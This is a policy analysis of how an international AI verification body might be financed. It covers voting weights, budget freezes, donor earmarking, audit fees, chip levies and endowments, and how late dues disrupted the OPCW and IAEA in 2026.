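Equal votes make it harder for a rich state to buy a favourable finding, but they also let states that pay very little vote for spending that others must fund. If the example has 50 smaller members, A and B hold two of the 52 votes but pay half the bill under the 25 per cent ceiling, including half of any increase the majority approves.

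In practice, a majority of members can't always make the largest payers fund what it votes for. In 1981 the IAEA's General Conference, in which every member has a vote, called for the agency to fund its technical assistance from the regular budget or another equally predictable source. Findlay reports that the main donors remained opposed to using the regular budget, and that this part of the resolution was not carried out. The members settled on voluntary targets instead.

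Weighted votes would bring formal power closer to real power, and a large state might be more willing to join if the others could not easily outvote it. But weighted votes could also let a large state block findings against itself. With votes in proportion to uncapped dues, A would hold 75 per cent and could block any such finding alone. With the 25 per cent ceiling, A and B would each hold a quarter. If a finding needed two-thirds of the votes, A could block it with the support of members holding a little over 8 per cent of the votes.

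Weighting votes by declared compute would partly offset the incentive to under-declare and pay lower dues, because a state would gain influence by declaring more. However, it would not lead a state to reveal a forbidden programme, and it would give the most power to the states that most need checking.

As a compromise, the IMO reserves Council seats for certain states instead of weighting votes. Ten seats go to the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services and ten to those with the largest interest in seaborne trade. IMO (2025) lists Liberia and Panama in the first group, along with the United States and China. An AI body could reserve some board seats for the states with the most compute, and others for states that make chips or mainly use AI from abroad.

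A verification body could also use different voting systems for its budget and for findings that a state had broken the rules. Large payers could have more weight in budget votes, since they have a legitimate interest in controlling costs. On findings, each board member could have one vote, except the accused state, which would have none. A large payer could still punish the body for a finding by voting down its next budget, so this separation would work only if the budget had some protection.

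### Budgets that do not grow

The largest payers can also control spending by agreeing among themselves that budgets should not grow. Carlson and Tilemann, in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, trace this policy to the Geneva Group, whose major, mainly Western contributors have consulted on the costs of international organisations since the 1960s. In the 1980s the group began to insist on zero real growth, under which a budget rises only with prices. It later moved to zero nominal growth, under which the budget stays the same and inflation reduces what it buys. As of 2023, the WTO's budget had not increased in nominal terms since 2012.

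In a body with equal votes, zero real growth protects the few members that pay most from having their bills raised by a majority that pays little. It can also force an organisation to choose its priorities. Findlay describes how Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, asked each department to cut its budget by 5 per cent and bid for the money to start new projects. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews the management of UN organisations, found that zero real growth had encouraged the agency to look for savings and keep reforming.

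Findlay nevertheless thinks the policy has done harm, most of which shows only over many years. The IAEA's laboratories near Vienna fell behind and for a time did not meet the agency's own safety and security recommendations. The agency spent about 0.6 per cent of its budget on training, while many other UN organisations spent around 1 per cent. It also could not afford wide-area environmental sampling, which could help find undeclared nuclear sites. Such budget limits hamper the search for undeclared activity because an organisation has to keep up routine inspections of declared sites and can more easily postpone new methods.

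Even zero real growth is hard to obtain when prices rise quickly. Mayhew and Kirsten report that the IAEA needed an 11.6 per cent increase in 2023 to keep pace with inflation, but its members approved 6.6 per cent. Under zero nominal growth, the invented body's budget would stay at €120 million. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, that budget would buy only as much after ten years as €89 million buys today. If the body cut inspections in proportion, it would carry out about 55 a year instead of 74, probably while the number of data centres was growing.

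A zero-growth budget suits an organisation whose work is stable, and AI verification would take a long time to become stable. To avoid a yearly fight over money, members could agree in advance that the budget would rise with the number of declared sites. But a state that left sites out of its declaration would then also reduce the money available for finding them. Linking the budget to world chip production would avoid this, if the body could get production figures from several sources.

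## Voluntary money, fees and payment by the inspected

When members freeze the regular budget, an organisation that wants to do more must find money elsewhere. Governments and foundations can make voluntary contributions, or the organisation can charge the states and companies it inspects. Some writers have also suggested an endowment or a levy on the regulated industry. Almost any of these sources can be cut off, and the danger to a verification body is greatest when whoever can do so is also under inspection.

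### What donors get for their gifts

*Funding Global Governance* (Daugirdas 2021) uses the World Health Organization (WHO) as its main example of an organisation that depends on donations, which had recently made up more than 80 per cent of WHO's funding. Governments like to earmark their donations because they can then choose the projects they think will work, or the ones they can most easily defend in their own legislatures. Around 2004 WHO created a category for donations that its director-general could spend freely, but in 2016–17 only 4 per cent of donated money went into it.

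A donor can decline to renew a gift, which gives it influence over what the organisation does. Margaret Chan, then head of WHO, complained in 2012 that voluntary funding "lets resources drive priorities". The next year WHO's members began to approve the whole budget instead of only the part that came from compulsory dues. They also set ceilings on how much WHO could collect for each of six categories of work. Ceilings can stop donors from inflating a favourite programme, but they don't oblige anyone to fund an unpopular one. The members also gave the director-general more freedom to spend dues on programmes that donors neglected.

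Some donors have also barred WHO from using their money in countries they sanction, or required it to hire their nationals. WHO's lawyers screen gifts for such conditions, but WHO has no formal list of which ones to reject.

The UN refugee agency is a more recent case. Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) reports that far-right governments, when they fund the agency at all, are much more likely than other donors to pay for projects that return migrants, although returns are not one of the agency's primary objectives. The shift is small compared with the recent American cuts, but it could change the agency's mix of projects without a vote by its members.

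Gifts are most dangerous to a verification body when it has to criticise a donor. In 2016 the UN put the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen on its list of parties that commit grave violations against children in armed conflict. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for UN counterterrorism and humanitarian programmes, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed the coalition from the list. He said publicly that he had feared millions of other children would suffer if countries withdrew their money. Officials who give way to a donor seldom admit it, so this case is unusually good evidence of donor influence.

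The evidence from WHO is weaker. Its reports on whether states follow the international rules on disease outbreaks do not name the states that break them. Daugirdas suggests that dependence on voluntary contributions may help explain WHO's reluctance to criticise members, but WHO also needs governments to let its experts in, which would be enough reason to avoid criticising them. The UN human rights office got 63 per cent of its $179 million budget from voluntary contributions in 2019 and still criticised governments frequently.

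The number of donors probably matters. Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied over 80 per cent of the budget of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, and commentators have linked this to its limited interest in human rights violations committed under counterterrorism laws. An AI verification body with two dominant donors would be in a similar position.

### The IAEA's extrabudgetary money

The IAEA calls gifts "extrabudgetary" because they come on top of the regular budget. According to its figures for 2026, they must cover nearly a quarter of the funding needed for nuclear verification.

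Findlay shows that donors' priorities differ from those in the agreed budget. Donors paid for most of the agency's substantive work on nuclear security, which helps states protect nuclear material from theft, and they gave more for nuclear safety after the Fukushima accident. In 2010 the United States started a fund for peaceful uses of nuclear technology with $50 million. Findlay notes that the fund met real demand, but the United States also meant it to placate developing countries unhappy with the slow pace of nuclear disarmament.

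It is debatable whether this distorts the agency's work. A gift that only adds to what members have agreed takes nothing from other programmes, and it lets a donor support useful work that a majority would not vote to fund. But staff must spend time raising, managing and reporting on gifts, and Findlay found that neither the donors nor the regular budget provided extra money for this. The Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* also argues that UN agencies spend more time on donors' preferences and less on their own long-term strategies as a result.

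Voluntary contributions also make recruitment harder. The IAEA could offer only one-year contracts for posts funded this way, and Findlay reports that it lost many chances to hire leading experts who would not leave secure jobs for them. An AI body would have the same problem and would be competing with AI companies for staff.

Gifts do not reliably fill the gaps either. In 2016 the IAEA expected €7.6 million in gifts for safeguards and still had €13.5 million of unfunded safeguards work. It needed €20.6 million from donors to renovate its laboratories for nuclear applications, and had raised €8.3 million from 12 states by July 2015. Donors can also cut their contributions at the same time. According to the OECD, total contributions to multilateral development organisations, including core funding, fell from a record $107.6 billion in 2023 to $91.3 billion in 2024.

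According to Findlay, €22.2 million of the American money for IAEA safeguards in 2013, well over a third, was voluntary, so Washington could have withheld it without breaking any obligation. Carlson and Tilemann write in The Korea Times that China has since become a significant donor too, and warn that such funding can give donors disproportionate influence and weaken the agency's neutral character. The United States and China, the two largest payers of compulsory dues and the two leading AI powers, can therefore put pressure on the agency through voluntary funding as well as dues.

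Daugirdas points out, however, that organisations can raise gifts quickly in a crisis and that gifts soften the effect when a member withholds its dues, as emergency gifts to the OPCW did in 2026.

### Limits on donors, and two donors too large for them

Daugirdas suggests that organisations could require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap the share that any one donor may supply, and list the conditions that donors may not attach. She offers these as options and thinks it is too early to draft exact rules while outsiders know so little about current practice. Curl recommends them for an AI organisation, but would list the restrictions that donors may attach instead of those they may not. In his example, a donor could restrict its money to vaccines but not to coronavirus vaccines made in its own country.

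The cap causes a problem when two donors have most of the money. Suppose the invented body wants €10 million for new instruments. A and B, the states with the most compute, could each pay for all of it, while the smaller members together can raise €2 million.

| Cap per donor | Largest possible project if A and B both give | Largest possible project if only A gives |
|---|---|---|
| None | €10 million | €10 million |
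| 40 per cent | €10 million | €3.3 million |
| 25 per cent | €4 million | €2.7 million |

With a 40 per cent cap, A and B can give €4 million each and the project goes ahead in full. If B refuses, A may give only €1.3 million, and the body can buy a third of the instruments. The cap reduces A's influence but gives B something close to a veto, which is a bad trade-off if the body wants the instruments mainly for inspecting B. A lower cap makes the body less dependent on A and B but leaves it with much less money.

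A minimum number of donors would achieve little here, because A could persuade a few allies to contribute token sums. A cap on each project would still let A pay 40 per cent of the cost of every project, which would leave the body as a whole as dependent on A as before.

A list of the restrictions donors may place on their money should work better, since it doesn't depend on how many donors there are. The body could accept money for chip-counting instruments but refuse money that is only for inspecting B, or that comes on condition that the instruments never go to A's data centres. Donors might then make their demands informally, as Daugirdas warns. Staff would also find it hard to refuse a large gift that a competing organisation might accept.

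Another of Curl's principles, which offers more protection, is that an AI organisation should be able to carry out its core functions even if it lost every voluntary contribution. Under this principle, the invented body would pay for all 74 inspections from its regular budget and use voluntary contributions for extras such as a trial of new sensors. A donor that stopped giving could then delay only those extras.

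### Gifts for building AI capacity

Voluntary money suits some international work on AI much better. In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General published a report on ways to finance AI capacity in countries that have little of it. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the report describes a global fund, with an initial target of $1–3 billion, to help countries obtain a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models.

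Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding. Large technology platforms might also donate 0.01–0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, digital-asset exchanges could contribute, and development banks could co-finance projects with the fund. The report also suggests bonds that raise money early against donors' later pledges, and debt relief for countries that commit to building AI capacity.

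A fund like this is still useful if donors give only half of what it asks for, because it can help some of the countries. If donors favor certain countries, the result is unfair, but those countries still benefit. Inspections that cover only the states donors care about are much less useful, because a developer can move a forbidden training run to a state that nobody is paying to inspect. The fund's recipients also want what it provides, and unlike an inspectorate, it never has to report that one of its donors has broken a treaty.

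### Making the inspected state pay

The Chemical Weapons Convention's text, on the OPCW's *Article IV* page, requires a state that possesses chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and for the inspections that verify their storage and destruction, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise. According to the Italian institute IAI, Article V sets the same rule for former chemical weapons factories, and possessor states pay partly by reimbursing the OPCW for its inspections.

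The principle is easy to defend. Only a few states had declared such weapons, and these inspections were needed only because those states had weapons that the convention obliged them to destroy. It would have been odd to make countries that had never owned any share the cost.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the OPCW had overestimated its income from reimbursements for inspections and had been slow to collect it. This problem, along with unpaid dues and underestimated staff costs, contributed to a deficit of over $2.8 million in 2000. By June 2002, states with chemical weapons facilities owed more than $2 million for inspections completed over the previous two years, and the United States alone owed more than $1.4 million. In January 2024, after the last declared stockpile had been destroyed, the OPCW still kept an account of outstanding inspection invoices (OPCW, 2024).

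Reimbursements are awkward to budget for because they depend on how many inspections take place. If a destruction plant opens late, inspectors make fewer visits and the organisation bills less, but it has already hired the inspectors. When visits do take place, the organisation pays for them months before it is reimbursed.

The inspected state can withhold this money by not paying the invoice. The inspection is already over, so at first the state gains little beyond what is in effect an interest-free loan. Later, the organisation runs short of cash for other inspections, including those in countries that have paid.

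Requiring the possessor to pay would be a poor general rule for AI. AI chips are lawful and useful, and a state that owns many of them has no duty to get rid of them. The payments would continue indefinitely and fall mainly on the states with the most compute, with the same result as a compute formula without a ceiling. The convention does not apply the rule to ordinary chemical plants, which are the closer parallel to data centres.

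The price of an inspection would also cause trouble. The invented body's whole budget divided by its 74 inspections gives an average cost of about €1.6 million, but each additional inspection costs only about €0.4 million. If the body charged the average, it would profit from every extra inspection, and inspected states could accuse it of inspecting for the money.

The rule would suit a narrower case, in which a state has admitted breaking the agreement or the members have found that it did. If the body then needed ten extra inspections to confirm that the state had dismantled a forbidden cluster of chips, it could charge the state €4 million for them. As with chemical weapons, the work would have a clear cause and an end. A state that disputed the finding would probably refuse to pay, so each member with large data centres could place a deposit with the body on joining.

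### Audit fees from AI companies

Some organisations earn money by selling products and services that companies want. Curl reports that the International Organization for Standardization got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on sales of its technical standards. The International Telecommunication Union covered 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget from sources such as publications and filing fees for radio frequencies. The IAEA has less to sell, and Findlay cautions that if it charged for safety reviews, some states might stop asking for them.

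Curl proposes compulsory audits for an AI organisation that enforces standards. Member states would pass laws obliging leading AI companies to undergo them, so a fee wouldn't deter anyone from being audited. He counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, and suggests a fee of around $200,000 each. That comes to $9 million a year, which he rounds up to $10 million. Even if a dollar were worth a euro, $9 million would be 7.5 per cent of the invented body's €120 million.

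The companies could afford far more. To raise the whole €120 million, the body would have to charge each of the 45 about €2.7 million. According to Curl, companies listed on American stock exchanges spend an average of $2.2 million a year complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's financial reporting rules, so the higher fee would not be extreme for a leading AI company.

A company could try to stop its payments by taking the body to court or moving to a country without an audit law, but the government that passed the law has more power over the payments because it can repeal the law. If 30 of the 45 companies had their headquarters in state A, A's legislature could remove two-thirds of the fee income with one vote. This would also protect A's companies from audits. The risk is acceptable if fees fund a small part of the budget. If fees paid for everything, A would have as much power over the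 body as it would under a compute formula without a ceiling.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the method of payment can affect what auditors report. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants.

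For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover a proper audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which for most of them was less than the measurements cost. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

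Under the old system, auditors often falsely reported that plants met the legal limits. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, they reported 7 per cent of the ordinary plants as above the limit, while repeat measurements showed 59 per cent above it. They reported 73 per cent of these plants as within a narrow range just under the limit, but repeat measurements showed only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

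The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring more honest auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still reported too many plants as just below the limit.

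The lesson for audits of AI companies is that each company should pay its fee into a common pool and the verification body should choose the auditor. The companies' accord of September 2026 has no common auditor, which leaves room for the conflict of interest found in Gujarat. The experiment was easier in one respect than a real scheme would be, because the researchers had raised the pool's money themselves, so no plant could threaten to stop paying into it.

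Less of this applies to states. An international body already employs its inspectors and pays them from a central budget, so an inspected state cannot replace an inspector with a more lenient one. The body could still assign inspectors at random and have a second team repeat a fifth of its inspections. For the invented body, that would mean about 15 repeat inspections a year, costing about €6 million. Repeat inspections would work well for counting chips, but less well for judging whether a model is safe, because two competent teams could honestly disagree.

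These measures protect the inspector from the inspected state, but a state that provides a large part of the body's income can still put pressure on the director. Gujarat's regulator also had power over the plants, about a tenth of which had their water or electricity cut off as a penalty at least once in the year before the experiment. An international body has no such power over its members, so more truthful reports would not necessarily change what states do.

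### A levy on chips

A levy would place a small charge on the regulated industry. For nuclear power, Findlay cites a calculation that 0.015 cents per kilowatt-hour would have raised $360 million worldwide in 2014. The equivalent for AI could be a charge on every specialised chip sold. If yearly sales were €100 billion, a levy of 0.12 per cent would cover the invented body's whole budget and add €30 to the price of a €25,000 chip.

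Under a sales levy, unlike dues based on declared compute, a state cannot lower its bill by declaring fewer chips. The seller pays, and it already has to answer to auditors, shareholders and tax offices for its accounts. A levy on computing time would be worse in this respect because it would depend on the operators' registers that inspectors are supposed to test.

Few companies make advanced chips, so the levy would be simple to collect and simple to stop. The sellers' home government could forbid them to pay, or hold the money and forward it only when satisfied with the body's work. That government would gain the same leverage as a large payer that withholds its dues, even if it had little compute of its own. Members could reduce this risk by having sellers pay the body directly, but the sellers would still be subject to national law. Findlay expected both industry and member states to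 resist a levy on nuclear power.

A single payment in advance would be harder to use as leverage. Thomas Shea, a safeguards specialist whose work Findlay discusses, proposed that the IAEA estimate the cost of applying safeguards to each new nuclear facility and that builders include it in the price. The owner of a large new data centre could pay for cameras, seals and several years of inspections before the centre opened. The owner and its government could then no longer withhold the money for those inspections, though they could still obstruct them.

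### An endowment

An endowment is a sum that an organisation invests so that it can spend the returns each year. Donors can influence the organisation while deciding whether to give, but they lose most of that influence once they have paid, if they cannot take the money back. The income would then not stop because of a late budget in one country or anger over a finding.

The obstacle to an endowment is the amount needed. If the invented body spent 4 per cent of its endowment each year, it would need €3 billion to cover its €120 million budget. An endowment of €300 million would provide €12 million a year, or 10 per cent of the budget. Members might also cut their dues because of the returns, which would leave the body no richer, although more of its income would be secure.

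Findlay recommends an endowment for the IAEA, with the returns used for exceptional needs instead of normal running costs, but thinks donations would be hard to attract, partly because people regard the agency's work as a job for governments. Private money has some precedent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, helped pay for the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel on condition that other donors matched its gift. The richest potential donors to an AI verification body would be AI companies and their owners. WHO refuses money from companies for its work on standards, and a verification body would have stronger reasons to refuse it from companies it inspects.

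The body could also build a fund from money left over at the end of each year. The IAEA usually returns unspent money to its members, but Findlay suggests keeping it for emergencies. In 2014 the IAEA gave back €2.8 million in unused gifts. At that rate, the invented body would need more than a century to build a €300 million endowment, not counting investment returns, but in one year it could save enough for seven extra inspections.

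## What late and unpaid contributions do to a verification body

Compulsory dues would have to pay for most of a verification body's work, since donors can stop giving and governments can block fees and levies. In 2026, unpaid dues left the UN, the IAEA and the OPCW all short of cash. Their experience shows fairly clearly how missing money disrupts an inspectorate, but whether it changes what inspectors report is much less clear.

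### Late payment, arrears, withholding and departure

Some members pay within the year but after the due date. The OPCW asks for payment within 30 days of its director-general's request, but a government whose financial year begins in October may pay in the last quarter every year without meaning any harm. China usually pays its UN dues in instalments, according to Bloomberg's *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026), and on 1 July it still owed about $430 million.

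Other members let the debt run on from one year to the next. When the OPCW adopted its budget for 2026, 32 of its 193 members were in arrears. Some may be short of money, and OPCW (2025) lists multi-year payment plans for such members among the items for decision on the Executive Council's agenda a month earlier. But the UN's largest debtor, the United States, is a rich country. It owed the UN's regular budget $2,037 million at the end of April 2026, according to El Universal's *En quiebra, la ONU; peligran misiones de paz* (2026). Its yearly share is about $767 million, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026), so it owed more than two and a half years' dues. By the end of May, 111 members had paid in full, including Bhutan and Cape Verde, whose bills were about $31,000.

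Russia has withheld part of its OPCW dues for years because it objects to one team of investigators.

Leaving is more drastic than withholding dues, because it also ends the state's duty to admit inspectors. If state A left the invented body, the remaining members would have to pay a third more to keep the budget at €120 million, and A's data centres would be outside the agreement. A state that stays without paying keeps its seat, its access to evidence about its rivals and, for a time, its vote. A large state therefore gives up less by not paying than by leaving, and can reverse the decision much more easily.

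Outsiders often can't tell why a state hasn't paid. The Hitavada describes the Trump administration as withholding UN money partly for ideological reasons, although it had agreed to pay some of it. The 2026 American shortfall at the OPCW came without any publicly reported demand. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had itself described two leading nonproliferation agencies as directly advancing American security. The motive doesn't change the cash balance, but it affects which remedy might work, since a payment plan can help a poor state but not a government that is withholding money to make a point.

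### How long the cash lasts

The invented body spends €10 million a month and has a reserve of €10 million. Under a 25 per cent ceiling, A and B each owe €30 million a year. Suppose every member that isn't late pays in full in January. If only A is late, the body has €100 million and can work until the end of October. If B is late too, it has €70 million, which lasts until the end of July.

| Who is late | Dues received in January | Cash runs out | Reserve needed to reach 1 December |
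|---|---|---|---|
| A, owing €30 million | €90 million | End of October | €20 million |
| A and B, owing €30 million each | €60 million | End of July | €50 million |
| A, owing €90 million (no ceiling) | €30 million | End of April | €80 million |

The reserve covers one month of spending, but A's dues cover three. A reserve that looks prudent as a share of the budget can still be small next to the largest member's dues. If the body charged strictly by compute, as in the last row, one late payer could stop the work in spring.

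Few organisations receive all their other dues in January. According to El Universal, the UN had collected only 52 per cent of its 2025 dues by the end of June. At that pace, the invented body would have received €62.4 million by the middle of the year. Without further payments, it would run out of money in the first week of August, even if no member had refused to pay.

All these dates assume that the body keeps spending as planned, but organisations short of money cut their spending. At the start of 2026 the UN Secretary-General warned that the UN's money would run out by July. In May a senior official, Catherine Pollard, told the General Assembly's budget committee that it would last until mid-August, and on 1 July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the end of August. According to Bloomberg, the UN had made its money last partly by spending less. When money lasts longer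 than forecast, the reason may therefore be only that the organisation has dropped some of its work.

### The OPCW in November 2026

OPCW director-general Sabrina Dallafior opened the yearly conference of its members on 23 November 2026 by warning that about €20 million of the year's dues, or some 25 per cent of the budget, had not arrived, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (2026). She said she had asked every division of the secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December and review its plans for 2027. The organisation had already used up an €8 million reserve, according to a Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

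In an email to staff the Friday before, Dallafior wrote that the "largest payer" had not made its full payment for 2026, without naming the United States. Greg Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons, told Reuters that as of October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution. *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), from the Russian agency ПРАЙМ, relayed the same percentage from a mid-October Washington Post report. The Reuters and Post reports may share a source.

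If the United States paid nothing more between October and the conference, it owed €13.6 million of the missing €20 million, or about two-thirds, and other members owed more than €6 million. If only the other members' share had been missing, the reserve could have covered it.

In October Dallafior said that members had paid less than 65 per cent of the year's dues, according to the Russian site Life.ru's *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн* (2026). That left at least €28 million outstanding, so roughly €8 million or more came in before the conference. The organisation had collected 77.77 per cent of its dues by the end of October 2021 and 77.91 per cent a year earlier, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). Even then, the director-general of the time complained that cash was arriving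 considerably later than expected, and the OPCW had run a cash deficit of €1.2 million in 2019. Late payment was already a long-standing problem, and it became a crisis when the largest contributor also paid late.

The OPCW's case is close to that of the invented body when A pays late. About a quarter of its dues were missing, and its reserve was about a tenth of its budget. At an even rate of spending, €60 million in dues and the €8 million reserve would have lasted until about the end of October. The OPCW was still open in late November, so it had presumably already slowed its spending or found other cash.

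The pause came at a bad moment for the work in Syria. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new Syrian authorities found large quantities of chemical weapons that his government had never declared. AP reported that in July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council approved plans to destroy some of this stock, including materials used to make a nerve agent, at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus. Dallafior's email listed deployments to Syria among the activities to be paused. According to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, Tammy Bruce, the American deputy ambassador to the UN, had earlier told the Security Council that finding and destroying the remnants was costly, and had backed the OPCW's call for voluntary contributions to the mission. Lawfare's editors, in their introduction to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz,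 2026), wrote that the United States had long supported such efforts and that this support was now in danger.

Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, but they tied the money to trust funds for areas such as Syria and training, according to elbalad.news' *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026). Together these gifts equal less than 9 per cent of the gap, and they can't pay for the OPCW's general running costs. The missions they support still need the staff, security and equipment that the regular budget provides, so Dallafior's pause included activities that donors partly fund.

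Business Standard's *Iran slams US over unpaid OPCW dues, warns of threat to global security* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, used the crisis to accuse Washington of hypocrisy over chemical arms. Such an accusation harms the late payer, but probably only slightly when its government already expects hostility from Tehran.

Dues that eventually arrive do not undo the damage, because money that could have paid for an inspection one year may go to headquarters security years later. When dues arrive too late for the OPCW to spend them in the year they were meant for, they become what its financial rules call a cash surplus. The organisation considers the term misleading, since most of these surpluses have come from late payments. In November 2025, its members put just over half of the €3.4 million surplus from 2023 into security and cybersecurity, €0.4 million into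 the Syria mission and the rest into the general budgets for 2026 and 2027.

### The IAEA's two warnings

In 2023 The Japan Times carried a Bloomberg report that the IAEA might soon run out of money to monitor the world's nuclear stockpiles. Draft documents showed a shortfall of about €220 million in a budget of €650 million. That budget presumably included voluntary contributions, because it is far above the regular budget. The United States and China owed the most. Their combined contributions were €137 million, so even if neither had paid anything for the year, at least €83 million of the shortfall must have had other causes.

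The amount of field work the agency did in 2023 and 2024 suggests that inspections did not collapse. That is a reassuring sign of its resilience, but it also gives members a reason to discount the next warning.

In May 2026, the EU told the agency's budget committee that outstanding contributions to the regular budget stood at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members had been due to pay for 2025, and called the increase unprecedented (EU, 2026). In the same statement, it described the agency's overall finances as stable and praised the agency for using 99.8 per cent of its regular budget. Both descriptions could be true, because an organisation can carry out its full programme while using up the cash it needs for the following year.

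A month later Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to the EU (2026). At an even rate of spending, the agency would have used about 62 per cent of its annual budget by mid-August.

Press reports have muddled how much of this was American and Chinese money. In The Korea Times, Carlson and Tilemann write that the two countries account for 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget, or roughly $250 million, and that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. The summary printed above their column gives $250 million as the whole budget, which is far too low. The agency's own scale assigns the two countries about 44 per cent of a regular budget of €442.1 million, or some €195 million, so $250 million is a rather high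 estimate of their joint share.

The agency was still operating after mid-August. On 9 September its board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations, the first such step in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters). In November the board approved the safeguards text for Saudi Arabia. Either enough money had come in or the agency had found further savings. Carlson and Tilemann still described the crisis as ongoing in September, and they list rescheduled and cancelled activities among the effects of financial uncertainty.

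### Russia and the attribution team

Russia's dispute with the OPCW is the clearest case of a member withholding contributions to get something it wanted. In June 2018, 82 countries voted to let the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, which led to the creation of its Investigation and Identification Team. Russia argued that this exceeded the OPCW's mandate and intruded on the authority of the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

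The first quarrel was over the OPCW's plan to pay for the new work from a special fund, using money left over from its 2016 budget. In January 2019, Russia's ambassador, Aleksandr Shulgin, said his country would not contribute and wanted its share of the surplus back, according to Topky.sk's *Rusko hrozí, že nezaplatí celý príspevok do rozpočtu OPCW na rok 2019*. If the OPCW refused, Russia would deduct that amount from its 2019 dues.

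Later that year Russia and its allies tried to block the whole budget for 2020 because it included money for the team. China also voted against the budget, which passed by 106 votes to 19, according to Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje*. OPCW decisions need a two-thirds majority, and 85 per cent of those voting for or against supported the budget. FDD (2024), a hawkish American think tank, concludes that Russia and its partners have been able to delay major decisions but not stop them.

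In December 2023, Russia's foreign ministry told the state outlet Sputnik that Russia and several partners would continue to withhold the part of their dues that pays for the OPCW team, though it called the regular contribution an obligation of every member (Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023)). The team kept working despite the withholding, issuing its first report in April 2020 and a second a year later. The second report found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on Saraqib in 2018.

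A member that deducts the cost of one programme from its dues can't easily cut that programme's funding. If the organisation pays for everything from a common pool and most members still want the programme, it gets its money and the loss falls on the budget as a whole. Partial withholding by a mid-sized contributor is therefore mostly a protest. The American shortfall of 2026 came with no known demand but did far more harm because it was larger.

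For an AI body, a large contributor that withholds money for specific activities is therefore less dangerous than one that pays its whole contribution late. State A could object to inspections of its military data centres and deduct their cost, perhaps €2 million, and the body could still carry them out. If State A instead paid its whole bill in December and blamed its legislature, it would disrupt inspections everywhere without having to defend an objection.

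### What an organisation cuts first

When contributions are late or unpaid, organisations first cut whatever they can without breaking a contract or a treaty. The IAEA looked for savings in staff benefits, among other things. The UN slowed hiring, and Ramanathan said he would find the money for the yearly gathering of world leaders by "stopping other payments". At the OPCW, Dallafior warned in October that technical assistance to members and the work of experts in Syria might suffer, and that staff were drawing up emergency financial plans instead of doing their main jobs. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, lack of money has cut meetings short.

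The IAEA's routine inspections have some protection because its agreements with states legally require them, which is why Grossi's warning in June was about legal obligations. Training and new missions have less protection, though both matter more than they seem to. elbalad.news lists travel, logistics, security and equipment among the expenses at risk at the OPCW, and says the organisation might be unable to respond to a new emergency, such as one in Sudan. A body that can make only its scheduled visits would struggle to follow up a tip about an undeclared site.

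Even routine inspections are at risk if the shortfall is large and the organisation learns of it late. Suppose A never pays its €30 million and the invented body, after using its reserve, must save €20 million. Each extra inspection costs about €0.4 million, so the body would have to cancel 50 of its 74 inspections to save that much from inspections alone. If it discovers the problem at the end of August, only about 25 will remain. Cancelling those would save €10 million at most, and in practice much less, because most of that money is pay for inspectors, who have contracts. The body would also have to cut equipment and computing, or stop paying people.

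Early notice therefore helps a good deal. Pollard asked UN members to pay sooner and to say as early as possible when they would pay. If A announced in January that its dues would arrive in December, the invented body could protect most of its inspections by delaying purchases and hiring fewer people from the start. A government that wanted to harm the body would say nothing, or promise payment "soon" all year.

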